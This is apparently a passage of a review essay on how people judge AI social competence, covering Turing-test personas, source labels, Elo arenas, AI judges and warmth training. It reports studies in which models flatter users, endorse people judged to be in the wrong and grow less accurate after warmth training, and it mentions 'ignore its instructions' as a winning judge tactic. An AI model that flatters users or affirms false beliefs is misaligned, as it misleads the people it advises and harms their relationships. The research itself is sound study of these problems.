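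Playing the character takes ability, because the model has to stay consistent for five minutes while a stranger asks whatever comes to mind, which ELIZA can't do. But choosing a character that will convince these judges is a separate skill, and the researchers made that choice. They had compared five prompts and seven models in an earlier study and kept the persona that performed best. GPT-4.5 had the same goal without the persona, but it didn't come up with an equally convincing character by itself. The rise from 36% to 73% therefore depended a good deal on what the researchers had learned about judges.

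The argument that a direct comparison with a human protects against tricks is less convincing. If a judge believes that slang is a sign of a human, the judge will pick the partner who uses more of it, even if the other is a real person who writes in full sentences. The protection only works if judges also consider something else. Many did, but the questions they favoured were not always useful. Asking about human experiences or the weather was among the least effective strategies, while saying something bizarre or telling the partner to ignore its instructions worked best.

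### Imitating someone the judge knows

Strangers have to judge a writing style against their idea of people in general, but the judges in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) could compare it with what they knew of a friend. In the paper's Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats with two partners, one a friend and the other pretending to be that friend. When all the players were human, judges identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds.

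The researchers then built a system to impersonate one of them. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, and could draw on 434,085 messages from his chats, his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were his friends and colleagues, and nobody told them that an AI was taking part. In ten rounds, the system competed against another friend who was imitating him, and judges took the system for the real researcher in seven. In 20 rounds, it competed against the researcher himself, and judges correctly picked him in 13.

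None of these results, including the 17 of 30, is reliably different from chance, so they don't show that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that the author is more convincing as himself than the system is.

In interviews, five of the seven judges who picked the system over the author said they had relied on writing style. Other judges noticed that the system overdid the author's style. It used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" in the same format, and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, when the author usually saves it for the end. One judge called the system incompetent, got no reaction, and said the author would have pushed back. Another recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party.

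Style moved these judgements in both directions. Friends could also check how their partner reacted to an insult or a shared memory, which is closer to testing social behaviour than counting emojis is. Someone meeting a chatbot for the first time has no such history to draw on. However, the system imitated only one man, and the researchers didn't check which cues led judges to the right answer.

### The name on the message

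A source label is what people are told about who wrote a message. Researchers can change people's impressions by changing the label while keeping the text the same.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply. An AI generated all the replies, but some participants believed that a human had provided theirs. These participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected that the human had used AI gave lower ratings.

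In the first study, participants wrote about a recent experience, then waited a minute for a reply that they believed either an AI or another participant was writing. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study as a class project with 272 people and a newer model, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Both of Zhao's groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so people still found replies with an AI label very empathic.

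The effect of an AI label depends on the kind of empathy a reply expresses. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary of the research by one author's institute, the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the label hardly affected ratings when the reply was designed to show that the writer understood the person's feelings. Ratings were lower under the AI label when the reply was designed to express shared feelings or concern. People seem readier to believe that an AI understands them than that it shares their feelings or cares about them. A lower empathy rating under an AI label is therefore weak evidence that people think the AI lacks social ability.

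### Medical advice under different names

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found a similar effect with answers to patients' questions about topics such as giving up smoking or fear of going out. In two studies with 2,280 people, everyone read the same answers. One group believed a doctor had written them, another believed an AI had, and a third believed a doctor and an AI had worked together.

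In the first study, people rated answers labeled as a doctor's a little under 0.3 standard deviations higher for empathy and reliability than answers labeled as coming from AI or from a doctor and AI together. In the second, people were also more willing to follow the advice if they thought it came from a doctor alone. The joint label was the accurate one, because ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited them, but answers with that label did no better than those labeled as AI.

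The labels did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand. They also had no clear effect on the researchers' only measure of actual behaviour, even though they changed some of the ratings. At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who thought it was a doctor's service, 19.3% did so, compared with 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the combination of the two. Saving a link, however, shows curiosity more than trust.

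*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026) reports that AI-written political messages moved people's support for a policy by almost 10 points out of 100. More than nine in ten of those who saw an AI label believed it, yet the messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who saw a human label. Here too, a message's persuasive effect evidently doesn't always depend on what people think of its author.

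### The label and the wording compared

These experiments used one text under several labels, so they can't show whether the label has a large effect compared with the text. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both. They took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with a doctor's answer and one from ChatGPT, and showed each of 1,454 people one question with one answer. Half the possible combinations had a false label. The table shows the average empathy rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

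| | Label: doctor | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT wrote it** | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| **A doctor wrote it** | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's text raised ratings by about one point (down the columns), and labelling an answer as a doctor's raised them by about 0.3 (across the rows). The wording had at least three times the effect of the label, and people who knew they were reading a chatbot's answer still found it more empathic than a doctor's.

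Eleven assistants who didn't know who had written the answers then looked for differences between the texts. ChatGPT's answers contained more reassurance, more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings and more collaborative language. The doctors' answers seemed much more hurried (2.4 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.1 for ChatGPT's). The doctors were answering strangers on a forum, and may well be more patient in their own practice.

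The size of the label effect is less certain than the size of the wording effect. Ruben and colleagues excluded everyone who couldn't correctly name the author they had been told about. The final sample had 978 people who were given the doctor label and only 476 who were given the chatbot label. If the groups started out about equal, this exclusion removed far more people from the chatbot groups, perhaps including many who found the label hard to believe.

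A label can also change how people treat their partner. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had students take turns answering personal questions with a partner, whose answers a human or a language model had written beforehand. Students who believed the partner was an AI felt less close to it afterwards and wrote shorter answers. In a live conversation, shorter answers would give a chatbot less information to respond to, so an AI label might lower its tested competence as well as its ratings. An experiment with fixed replies would miss this effect.

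When the students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people in conversations about deep topics (4.5 compared with 3.9 on a nine-point scale). This was probably because the AI's answers revealed more personal details. These details were invented, as the model was playing fictional students.

### Rating AI empathy and choosing it

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies of whether people who rate AI replies highly also choose to receive them. The replies were truthfully labelled as human or AI. In the first two studies, participants imagined painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each one, they chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply from that source and rated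 it. The third study included happy events, and in the fourth, participants described situations from their own lives.

| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Crisis responders and other highly rated writers | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4 | Online workers | 58% | 0.26 |

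In every study, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Inexperience with AI replies is unlikely to explain this preference, because participants in the first two studies made 20 choices each and could compare the results as they went. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so anyone who always avoided the AI is missing from its ratings, but few people did that in the first three studies. The preference was also moderate, since about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time.

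In the Social Science Research Institute's October 2026 *Q&A*, Cameron said that people who use AI more often don't seem more likely to choose its empathy. Cameron also suggested that people may accept a clumsier reply from someone who knows them. That could explain why a person would turn to a friend, but the humans in these studies were strangers.

Many of Rubin and colleagues' participants preferred to wait for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply at once, and according to the magazine Nautilus, 40% were willing to wait up to two years. This could mean that people think humans have more social ability, or that they want a person's attention for its own sake. Participants gave both kinds of reason, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that they expected a human to understand them better and to care more. Some chose to wait just so that a human would read their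 story, without getting any reply, so the reader's skill at replying can't have been what attracted them.

This makes it harder to use people's choices to measure how much social intelligence they attribute to an AI. A woman who takes her troubles to a friend rather than a chatbot may still believe that the chatbot would interpret her sister's text message more accurately. To find out what she believes, a researcher would do better to ask her which of them is more likely to interpret the message correctly.

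Wenger and colleagues also asked how much effort the writer had put into each reply. Participants thought the AI had tried harder than the humans, and the more effort they saw in a reply, the more empathic they found it. Some may have answered as if the AI were a person, but any who meant their answers literally were giving the AI credit for work that takes a language model almost no effort.

### Which way each cue errs

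A cue that changes people's ratings can make them more accurate. If people overestimate a chatbot, for example, an AI label that lowers their ratings brings them closer to the truth. We can call a rating over-attribution or under-attribution only if we know what the system can do. The scripted robot could not track beliefs, so anyone who credited it with that ability overestimated it. For most of the other systems, the experiments show only whether a cue raises or lowers ratings.

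| Cue | Effect on the impression | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Higher ratings, even for an ability the question didn't test | The system guessed or followed a script, so people credit it with too much |
| One wrong answer | Lower ratings of intelligence | A capable system slipped once, so people credit it with too little |
| Slang and short, casual messages | The system seems more human | People take a humanlike style for understanding and credit it with too much |
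| Rudeness or ignorance | Some people take the system for a human | The system has misunderstood, and people see a personality |
| Reassuring, unhurried wording | Higher ratings of empathy | The reply is kind but misreads the situation, so people credit it with too much |
| AI label | Lower ratings, mainly for sharing feelings and caring | People carry their doubts about its feelings over to its abilities and credit it with too little |

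Users of an ordinary chatbot usually know that it is an AI, which lowers their ratings somewhat, but they also read fluent, patient prose, which raises them. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the prose affected ratings much more than the AI label did, and in Wenger and colleagues' studies, AI replies were rated higher than human ones even when both were correctly labeled. Knowing that it's "only an AI" is therefore unlikely to protect people from a chatbot that writes warmly and guesses. Chatbot B, which congratulated the woman on her generous sister, would probably still seem empathic to her if every message were labeled "AI".

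## Competence scores that are made of human or AI judgements

Many published scores for social competence are ratings that people or language models give to what a system did. Ratings can change while the system's ability stays the same, which is a problem when a benchmark uses them as its score. Some of these scores are based only on the impression a system makes, so they don't measure tested social competence.

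*Perceived Social Intelligence as Evaluation of Socially Navigation* (Honour, Banisetty and Feil-Seifer, 2021) compared a robot that takes social norms into account when navigating with one that uses a conventional route planner. A polite robot can score worse on the usual measures, such as the time it takes to reach its goal, because politeness often takes longer. The researchers therefore measured performance with the short form of the Perceived Social Intelligence scales, which record people's impressions of a robot.

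The analysis covered ratings from 69 people, who watched simple animations, seen from above, of a polite robot and a conventional one. In one scenario, the polite robot joined the back of a queue and the conventional one cut in at the front. In another, the polite robot completed a circle of people and the conventional one drove into the middle. Viewers rated the polite robot as more socially intelligent in both. In the third scenario, which involved presenting a picture to a gallery visitor, the polite robot stood beside the picture, while the conventional one crossed the visitor's personal space and stopped in front of the picture. The ratings for this scenario did not differ significantly.

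The gallery result is hard to interpret. The conventional robot's behaviour may have been acceptable, or it may have been rude and people looking down at outlines on a white background didn't notice. There is no way to tell which, because the ratings are the only measure of performance. The queue has a second measure, whether the robot went to the back, which anyone can check without judging the robot's intelligence.

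### How Social Arena collects votes

Chatbot researchers use judgements on a much larger scale. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models in 5,702 invented social scenarios and collected 17,676 human votes.

In one scenario, Alex and Jamie are former colleagues from a technology company. Alex left to start a business, which has just raised money, while Jamie stayed and now faces a reorganisation. They meet in a café, and Jamie mentions working three weekends in a row and answering emails at 2 a.m. Two anonymous models each write Alex's private thoughts, followed by a reply of one to three sentences.

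Annotators then decide whether A is better, B is better, both are good or both are poor. They give separate labels for seven kinds of mental state, such as emotions and beliefs, for the thinking as a whole and for the behaviour. At least three annotators judge each comparison, and the majority decides. If all three disagree, the researchers discard the comparison.

Under the guidelines, thoughts that misread someone's intention or emotion lose the comparison, whatever their other qualities. A reply that solves the immediate problem but makes the character look weak in the long run shouldn't win either. Annotators had to support each label with citations from the models' responses, and the researchers removed the work of anyone who passed fewer than 75% of the spot checks in a batch. All three annotators agreed in 39% of cases, compared with the 6% expected from random labels. The winning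 response was longer in only 51% of comparisons, so length hardly mattered.

These votes are much more careful than a customer's star rating, but they are still judgements of how a reply comes across. Jamie doesn't exist, so nobody can ask him how he took the reply or check an annotator's prediction that it would save the friendship.

### The Elo rating

Wang and colleagues turn the votes into a ranking with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. A model's expected score against an opponent depends only on its lead in rating points, d:

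E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no lead, E is 0.5. With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is 1 / 1.56 = 0.64. The model should then win 64% of its comparisons, counting a draw as half a win. With a lead of 200 points, it should win 76%.

After each comparison, the rating changes by K × (S − E). S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the expected score, and K sets how fast ratings move. If K is 32, a model with a 100-point lead gains 11.5 points for a win but drops 20.5 for a loss, because a loss is less expected. The final ratings can depend on the order of the comparisons. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, avoids this by fitting all the results at once with a related method, the Bradley–Terry model.

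An Elo rating depends only on how models compare with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them are good. The ratings could be the same whether every model understood a social situation or every model misread it. Social Arena's annotators distinguish "both good" from "both poor", but the standard Elo formula treats both as a draw.

A single Elo score doesn't show why a model won. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) cites research in which such scores gave fluent style too much weight relative to factual correctness. A single score per model also can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

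*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) repeats another criticism, that one overall rating hides differences between tasks. Social Arena's own results support this. Its model rankings were fairly stable within each kind of scenario (friendship, family or romance) but correlated only weakly between kinds. The family ranking is therefore more useful than the overall one to someone choosing a chatbot to help with family quarrels.

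The differences can be large even within emotional support. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored nine models on questions with an answer key and used Elo to rate their replies to people with emotional problems. GPT-5 had the second-best score on the keyed questions in both Chinese and English, but its Elo rating was last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi-K2 scored much lower on the keyed questions, but its Elo rating was second in Chinese and first in English.

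GPT-5 tended to offer several solutions to choose from, while other models put the user's hurt into words. In English, it had the lowest rating of any model for natural expression but the second-highest for helping the user regulate emotions, a strength that its overall rank of eighth doesn't show.

### Staying in character

The written comments from Social Arena's annotators are more informative than its ranking. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract 51,203 judgements from the comments and grouped these by topic. Praise and criticism were fairly balanced for role-playing, which covers staying in character and moving the plot along, but criticism clearly dominated for reasoning about minds and for behaviour. Annotators were especially likely to criticise models for failing to calm conflicts or see a matter through.

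The paper calls this a "capability illusion". A model playing Alex can seem socially competent because it sounds like Alex, until somebody checks whether Alex understood Jamie and said something useful. If this is right, benchmarks that mainly reward convincing role-play will overestimate social intelligence.

This is plausible, but part of the contrast may come from the task. Staying in character for three sentences is fairly easy, while resolving a conflict in that space is very hard. A test with longer conversations would show whether the models can resolve one. The current benchmark ends after one reply because longer conversations cost more to annotate.

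### The person being helped and the bystander

Social Arena's annotators are third parties who read an exchange without taking part in it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 third parties read short accounts of good and bad experiences. Each account came with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. The readers rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the better reply.

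GPT-4 got higher average ratings in all four experiments. In the third, its replies averaged 4.08, compared with 3.47 for replies by volunteers from a crisis helpline. Its lead was 0.83 points when readers didn't know who had written each reply, and 0.38 when the replies were truthfully labeled.

The title describes this result accurately, because readers did perceive the AI as more compassionate. But the study doesn't show that GPT-4 comforts people better than crisis workers do. The researchers had invented the experiences, so the replies had no real recipients to comfort. The "expert humans" were five volunteers trained for telephone calls, not written messages. In another comparison, readers rated the volunteers no higher than ordinary people whom the researchers had selected for their compassionate writing. Either the helpline's training doesn't improve a short written reply, or untrained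 readers can't see the improvement.

The person being helped knows things a bystander doesn't, such as what she meant and how the reply made her feel. But her rating also depends on whether she wanted to talk to a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people which they would prefer for discussing an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute text conversation, only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. The AI had the same instructions in every conversation, so a developer could raise its average rating by surveying only people who prefer to talk to an AI.

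The two kinds of judge can also disagree about the same reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how communication experts, untrained online workers and language models rated 200 supportive conversations. For some of the conversations, the people who had received the support also gave ratings. On six of the nine questions about how the reply made the recipient feel, the recipients agreed more with the online workers (a median kappa of 0.33) than with the experts (0.11).

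This could mean that the experts missed what recipients value. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and online workers may instead have both given generous ratings out of politeness. The online workers did give higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the study's 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged that a reply dismissed somebody's feelings, at least one online worker thought it validated those feelings or showed understanding.

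### AI judges

Human votes are expensive, and Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on theirs. Many researchers therefore use a language model as the judge, as SOTOPIA did with GPT-4. The table shows how often AI judges and people matched trained annotators' reference labels on two sets of social interactions.

| What the judge decides | Guessing | AI judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Arena: A better, B better, both good or both poor | 25% | 43% to 45% | 84% |
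| Robot videos: social error, social competence or neither | 33% | 32% (best of 17) | 57% |
| Robot videos: social error or not | 50% | 55% (best of 17) | 77% |

The first row covers 152 comparisons and four judges: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. They seem to do better than guessing, but only about as well as a judge that always answered "B is better" would have done, if that label was as common in this sample as in the full set of votes (44%). The reasons in the AI judges' written comments matched the experts' in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 76% for a human annotator.

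The other rows come from *The Human Robot Social Interaction (HSRI) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Three trained annotators watched 440 videos of people talking with a social robot and marked where the robot did well or badly. Most of the 17 models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Some of the 17 read only a transcript, which is a handicap because the annotators most often marked the mechanics of conversation, such as waiting for one's turn to speak.

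The reference labels in this dataset are also partly about impressions. Lee and colleagues define a social error as behaviour that departs from what the user expects and makes the robot seem less socially competent to them. The annotators weren't the users, so they had to judge what the users would think of the robot. An AI judge that matched the annotators perfectly would have learned to predict their judgements, which isn't necessarily the same as recognising that the robot misunderstood someone.

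AI judges did much better in Kumar and colleagues' study than in Social Arena. The median agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.60, about the same as between two experts (0.58), while online workers reached only 0.33. The age of the models can't explain the difference, since Social Arena's judges were newer.

A likelier explanation is that the questions were different. Kumar and colleagues asked about one feature of a reply at a time. Agreement between Gemini and the experts was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which a reader can tell from the questions the supporter asks. It was only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's feelings. The experts also found that fairly hard to judge (agreement between pairs of experts was 0.35 to 0.51), but Gemini did worse. A developer who relied on Gemini's scores could miss dismissive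 replies, the ones most likely to hurt someone.

Agreement also looks better when researchers average over many votes. *JudgeArena* (2026) replaced human votes on general chatbot prompts with an AI judge's votes and calculated Elo ratings for 20 models. These differed from the human-based ratings by 54 points on average, which the paper calls a faithful approximation. Under the Elo formula, a model rated 54 points above another is expected to win 58% of the time. An error of that size may be small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but too large to rank two similar models. Social questions may also be harder to judge than general prompts.

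### Is there a standard outside human judgement?

Honour and colleagues defend their measure by pointing out that social behaviour doesn't always have the strict performance metrics that other robot behaviour has. This is a serious argument, because any measure of rudeness must rely at some point on what people think. Cutting into a queue is rude only because people object to it, and it would be fine in a society without queues. The robot is also there to benefit the people around it, so if its movement makes them uncomfortable, it has failed at part of its job.

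But some judgements are better evidence than others. People decide together what counts as rude, just as they decide what a word means, though any one person can still get it wrong. Once a norm exists, researchers can check whether a robot followed it. If the robot overtakes people in a queue, researchers can also ask those people, who know more about the experience than someone watching an animation of it.

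Whether judgements are a sound basis for a competence score depends on what the score is used to claim. Customers' ratings are the right measure of whether they find a company's chatbot kind. They are weak evidence that the chatbot understands customers, because a customer may not notice that it has misunderstood her.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) shows that trained judges with specific criteria can detect something that a general rating misses. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. The researchers then looked for three kinds of behaviour in the replies. If the woman with the wedding writes that her sister is selfish, a reply can soothe her by saying that her frustration makes sense, reframe the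 situation by suggesting that her sister may be hurt, or endorse her view by agreeing that her sister is selfish.

The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default version. The friend version endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite. When 94 untrained people read a sample of the replies, they rated all three versions about equally helpful (2.73 to 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4). When asked to look for each behaviour, they missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both found. Two AI judges given the same detailed criteria agreed fairly well with the trained annotators' average (0.63 to 0.72).

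Even the two trained annotators agreed only moderately on endorsement (0.40), and they double-coded just 60 replies. Endorsement isn't always wrong, since the sister may really be selfish. The study shows that the friend and the therapist behaved differently in a way that helpfulness ratings did not reveal, but it can't show which helped more because Chi and colleagues did not follow anyone up.

Researchers could answer that question by asking both the woman and her sister a month later whether they are on good terms. A charming but mistaken reply should do worse on this measure than on a rating given five minutes after the conversation. But a quarrel can end well or badly for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so a study would need many users and random assignment.

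Whether users come back is a poor substitute for these judgements, though it is easier to record. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted a human and didn't rate the AI's support as better.

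## Whether perceived competence can stand in for tested competence

Users' impressions are cheap. A chatbot company collects them whenever people press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, while expert annotators and follow-up interviews cost time and money. It would be convenient if good impressions were enough to show that a system is socially competent. The argument that they are enough has two premises and a conclusion:

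1. Users see the behaviour that matters.
2. Their impressions track its quality.
3. So a system with satisfied users is socially competent.

This argument has some merit, because a woman who pastes her sister's text into a chatbot has known her sister for decades and may notice a misreading that an annotator would miss. But the conclusion follows only if both premises hold for the kind of conversation an evaluator cares about, and still hold after developers start training models to earn good ratings.

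### What users can see when they rate a reply

If the woman rates chatbot B's congratulations straight away, she does so before she knows whether the advice was good. She can read the whole reply, but she can't tell whether her sister is hurt, what a better adviser would have said, or how the birthday weekend will go.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to find conversations in which a user might come away with false beliefs, leave value judgements to the AI, or act against their own values. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a thumbs-up more often than average. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

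Ratings were still above average when a transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, but far below average when a user had acted on Claude's words in a way that didn't fit their values. In a separate sample, the researchers found about 50 cases of users sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached to people such as romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

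Part of this contrast arises because the classifiers often recognised such cases by the user's regret, and a person who regrets a message is unlikely to thank the chatbot for it. The people who rate replies may also be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, we would expect this pattern if users judge advice well once they know the result and poorly before. The first premise is more plausible for a woman who rates the chatbot after her sister has answered than for one who rates it immediately, and most ratings are immediate.

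### Training models to be warm

The second premise would be doubtful if developers could make a model more appealing and less accurate in the same step. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports this result for five models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

For their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. Its instructions, which the preprint includes in full, were to write in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", acknowledge feelings, offer reassurance and say "we", but leave every fact unchanged. They then trained the five models on the rewritten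 replies.

To check that the training worked, they used a warmth score calculated from the text alone. An older language model, GPT-2, estimates how probable a reply is after an opening that suggests a close relationship and after one that suggests a distant one. In simplified form:

W = log P(reply | "My friend said") − log P(reply | "The stranger said")

A reply scores log 2, or about 0.69, if it is twice as probable coming from the friend, and 0 if it is equally probable from both. All five models scored much higher after two passes through the training data.

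In the preprint, such a score was the only evidence that the models had become warmer, and it doesn't measure anyone's impression. The 2026 version, published in Nature, adds human ratings, which confirmed that people perceive the trained models' replies as warmer. These ratings cover only warmth, so they don't show whether people thought the warm models understood them better.

The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions that have a checkable answer.

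| Test | Number of questions | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 125 | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 500 | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, after controlling for the model and the test. The abstract gives a higher figure, 10 to 30 points. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the research, most models will say that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

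When a question came with a sentence expressing sadness, the warm models fell further behind the original models, and the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Warm models were also more prone to sycophancy, meaning that they affirmed what users believed whether or not it was right. The gap was 11 points when the user added a wrong answer of their own ("I think the answer is London"), and 12.1 points when the user also included an emotional statement.

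Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (GSM8K), except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so retraining alone didn't cause the extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

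A developer who looked only at the general tests and at how warm people found the replies would have seen an improvement. These results are only indirect evidence about social competence, though. Naming the wrong birthplace for Yves Saint Laurent isn't a social failure, but agreeing with a sad person's false belief comes closer to one, because dealing with people effectively sometimes means telling them what they don't want to hear. The rise from 7.4 to 11.9 points with sadness is more relevant to social competence, since the question is the same and only the user's mood has changed. Ibrahim and colleagues also mention early evidence that warm models side with users too readily in personal advice. They don't report whether the warm models became worse at reading emotions, and the models may even have become better at it.

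Ibrahim and colleagues showed that a single round of training can make a model warmer but less accurate, and that the usual tests may not reveal the loss of accuracy. Their results don't show that warmth necessarily reduces accuracy. They used models from 2024 and a fairly simple training method, and they don't claim that every method would have the same effect. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

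### Friendliness, helpfulness and feeling understood

Some impressions are easier to inflate than others. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved as if it wanted to be friends with its users. Adding a fixed pattern to Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity made it more personal, humorous and emotionally expressive, and subtracting the pattern made it less so. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

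The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference in favour of the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Participants found the friendly and distant versions of the chatbot equally helpful, so charm evidently didn't affect everything they said about it. This supports the second premise. But the versions differed most in whether people felt that the AI understood them and was aware of their thoughts and feelings, which is the rating closest to attributed social intelligence. The friendlier versions may have understood people a little better, which the researchers didn't test, but it seems more likely that people mistook friendliness for understanding.

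People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that compares two chatbots after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much more engaging people will find the friendlier one a month later. People also preferred moderate friendliness to the most intense version.

### Advice that takes the user's side

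A proper test of the second premise would measure both accuracy, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and impressions, as Kirk and colleagues did, for the same advice, preferably advice about other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They studied what they call social sycophancy, where a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, not just a factual claim. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the model contradicts what the user said but still tells them what they hope to hear.

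They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. An AI judge classified the replies.

| Source of the questions | Number | How often humans endorsed the user | How often models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than humans |
| Reddit posts by people whom the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
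| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | not given | 47% |

In one of the Reddit posts, which The Decoder quotes, the poster had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

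The study's headline figure is that models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, and to mean percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% and a relative increase over zero is undefined. That rate is zero by design, since the researchers selected posts on which the community had ruled against the writer. The results on these posts show that models often excuse people who are in the wrong, but testing how well models recognise people who are in the right would require posts with the opposite verdict.

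Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such advice. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two of them. In the two vignette experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which the Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Half got a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and the other half got one that disapproved of their actions.

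The table shows how much the flattering replies changed participants' answers, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Vignettes, first experiment | Vignettes, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
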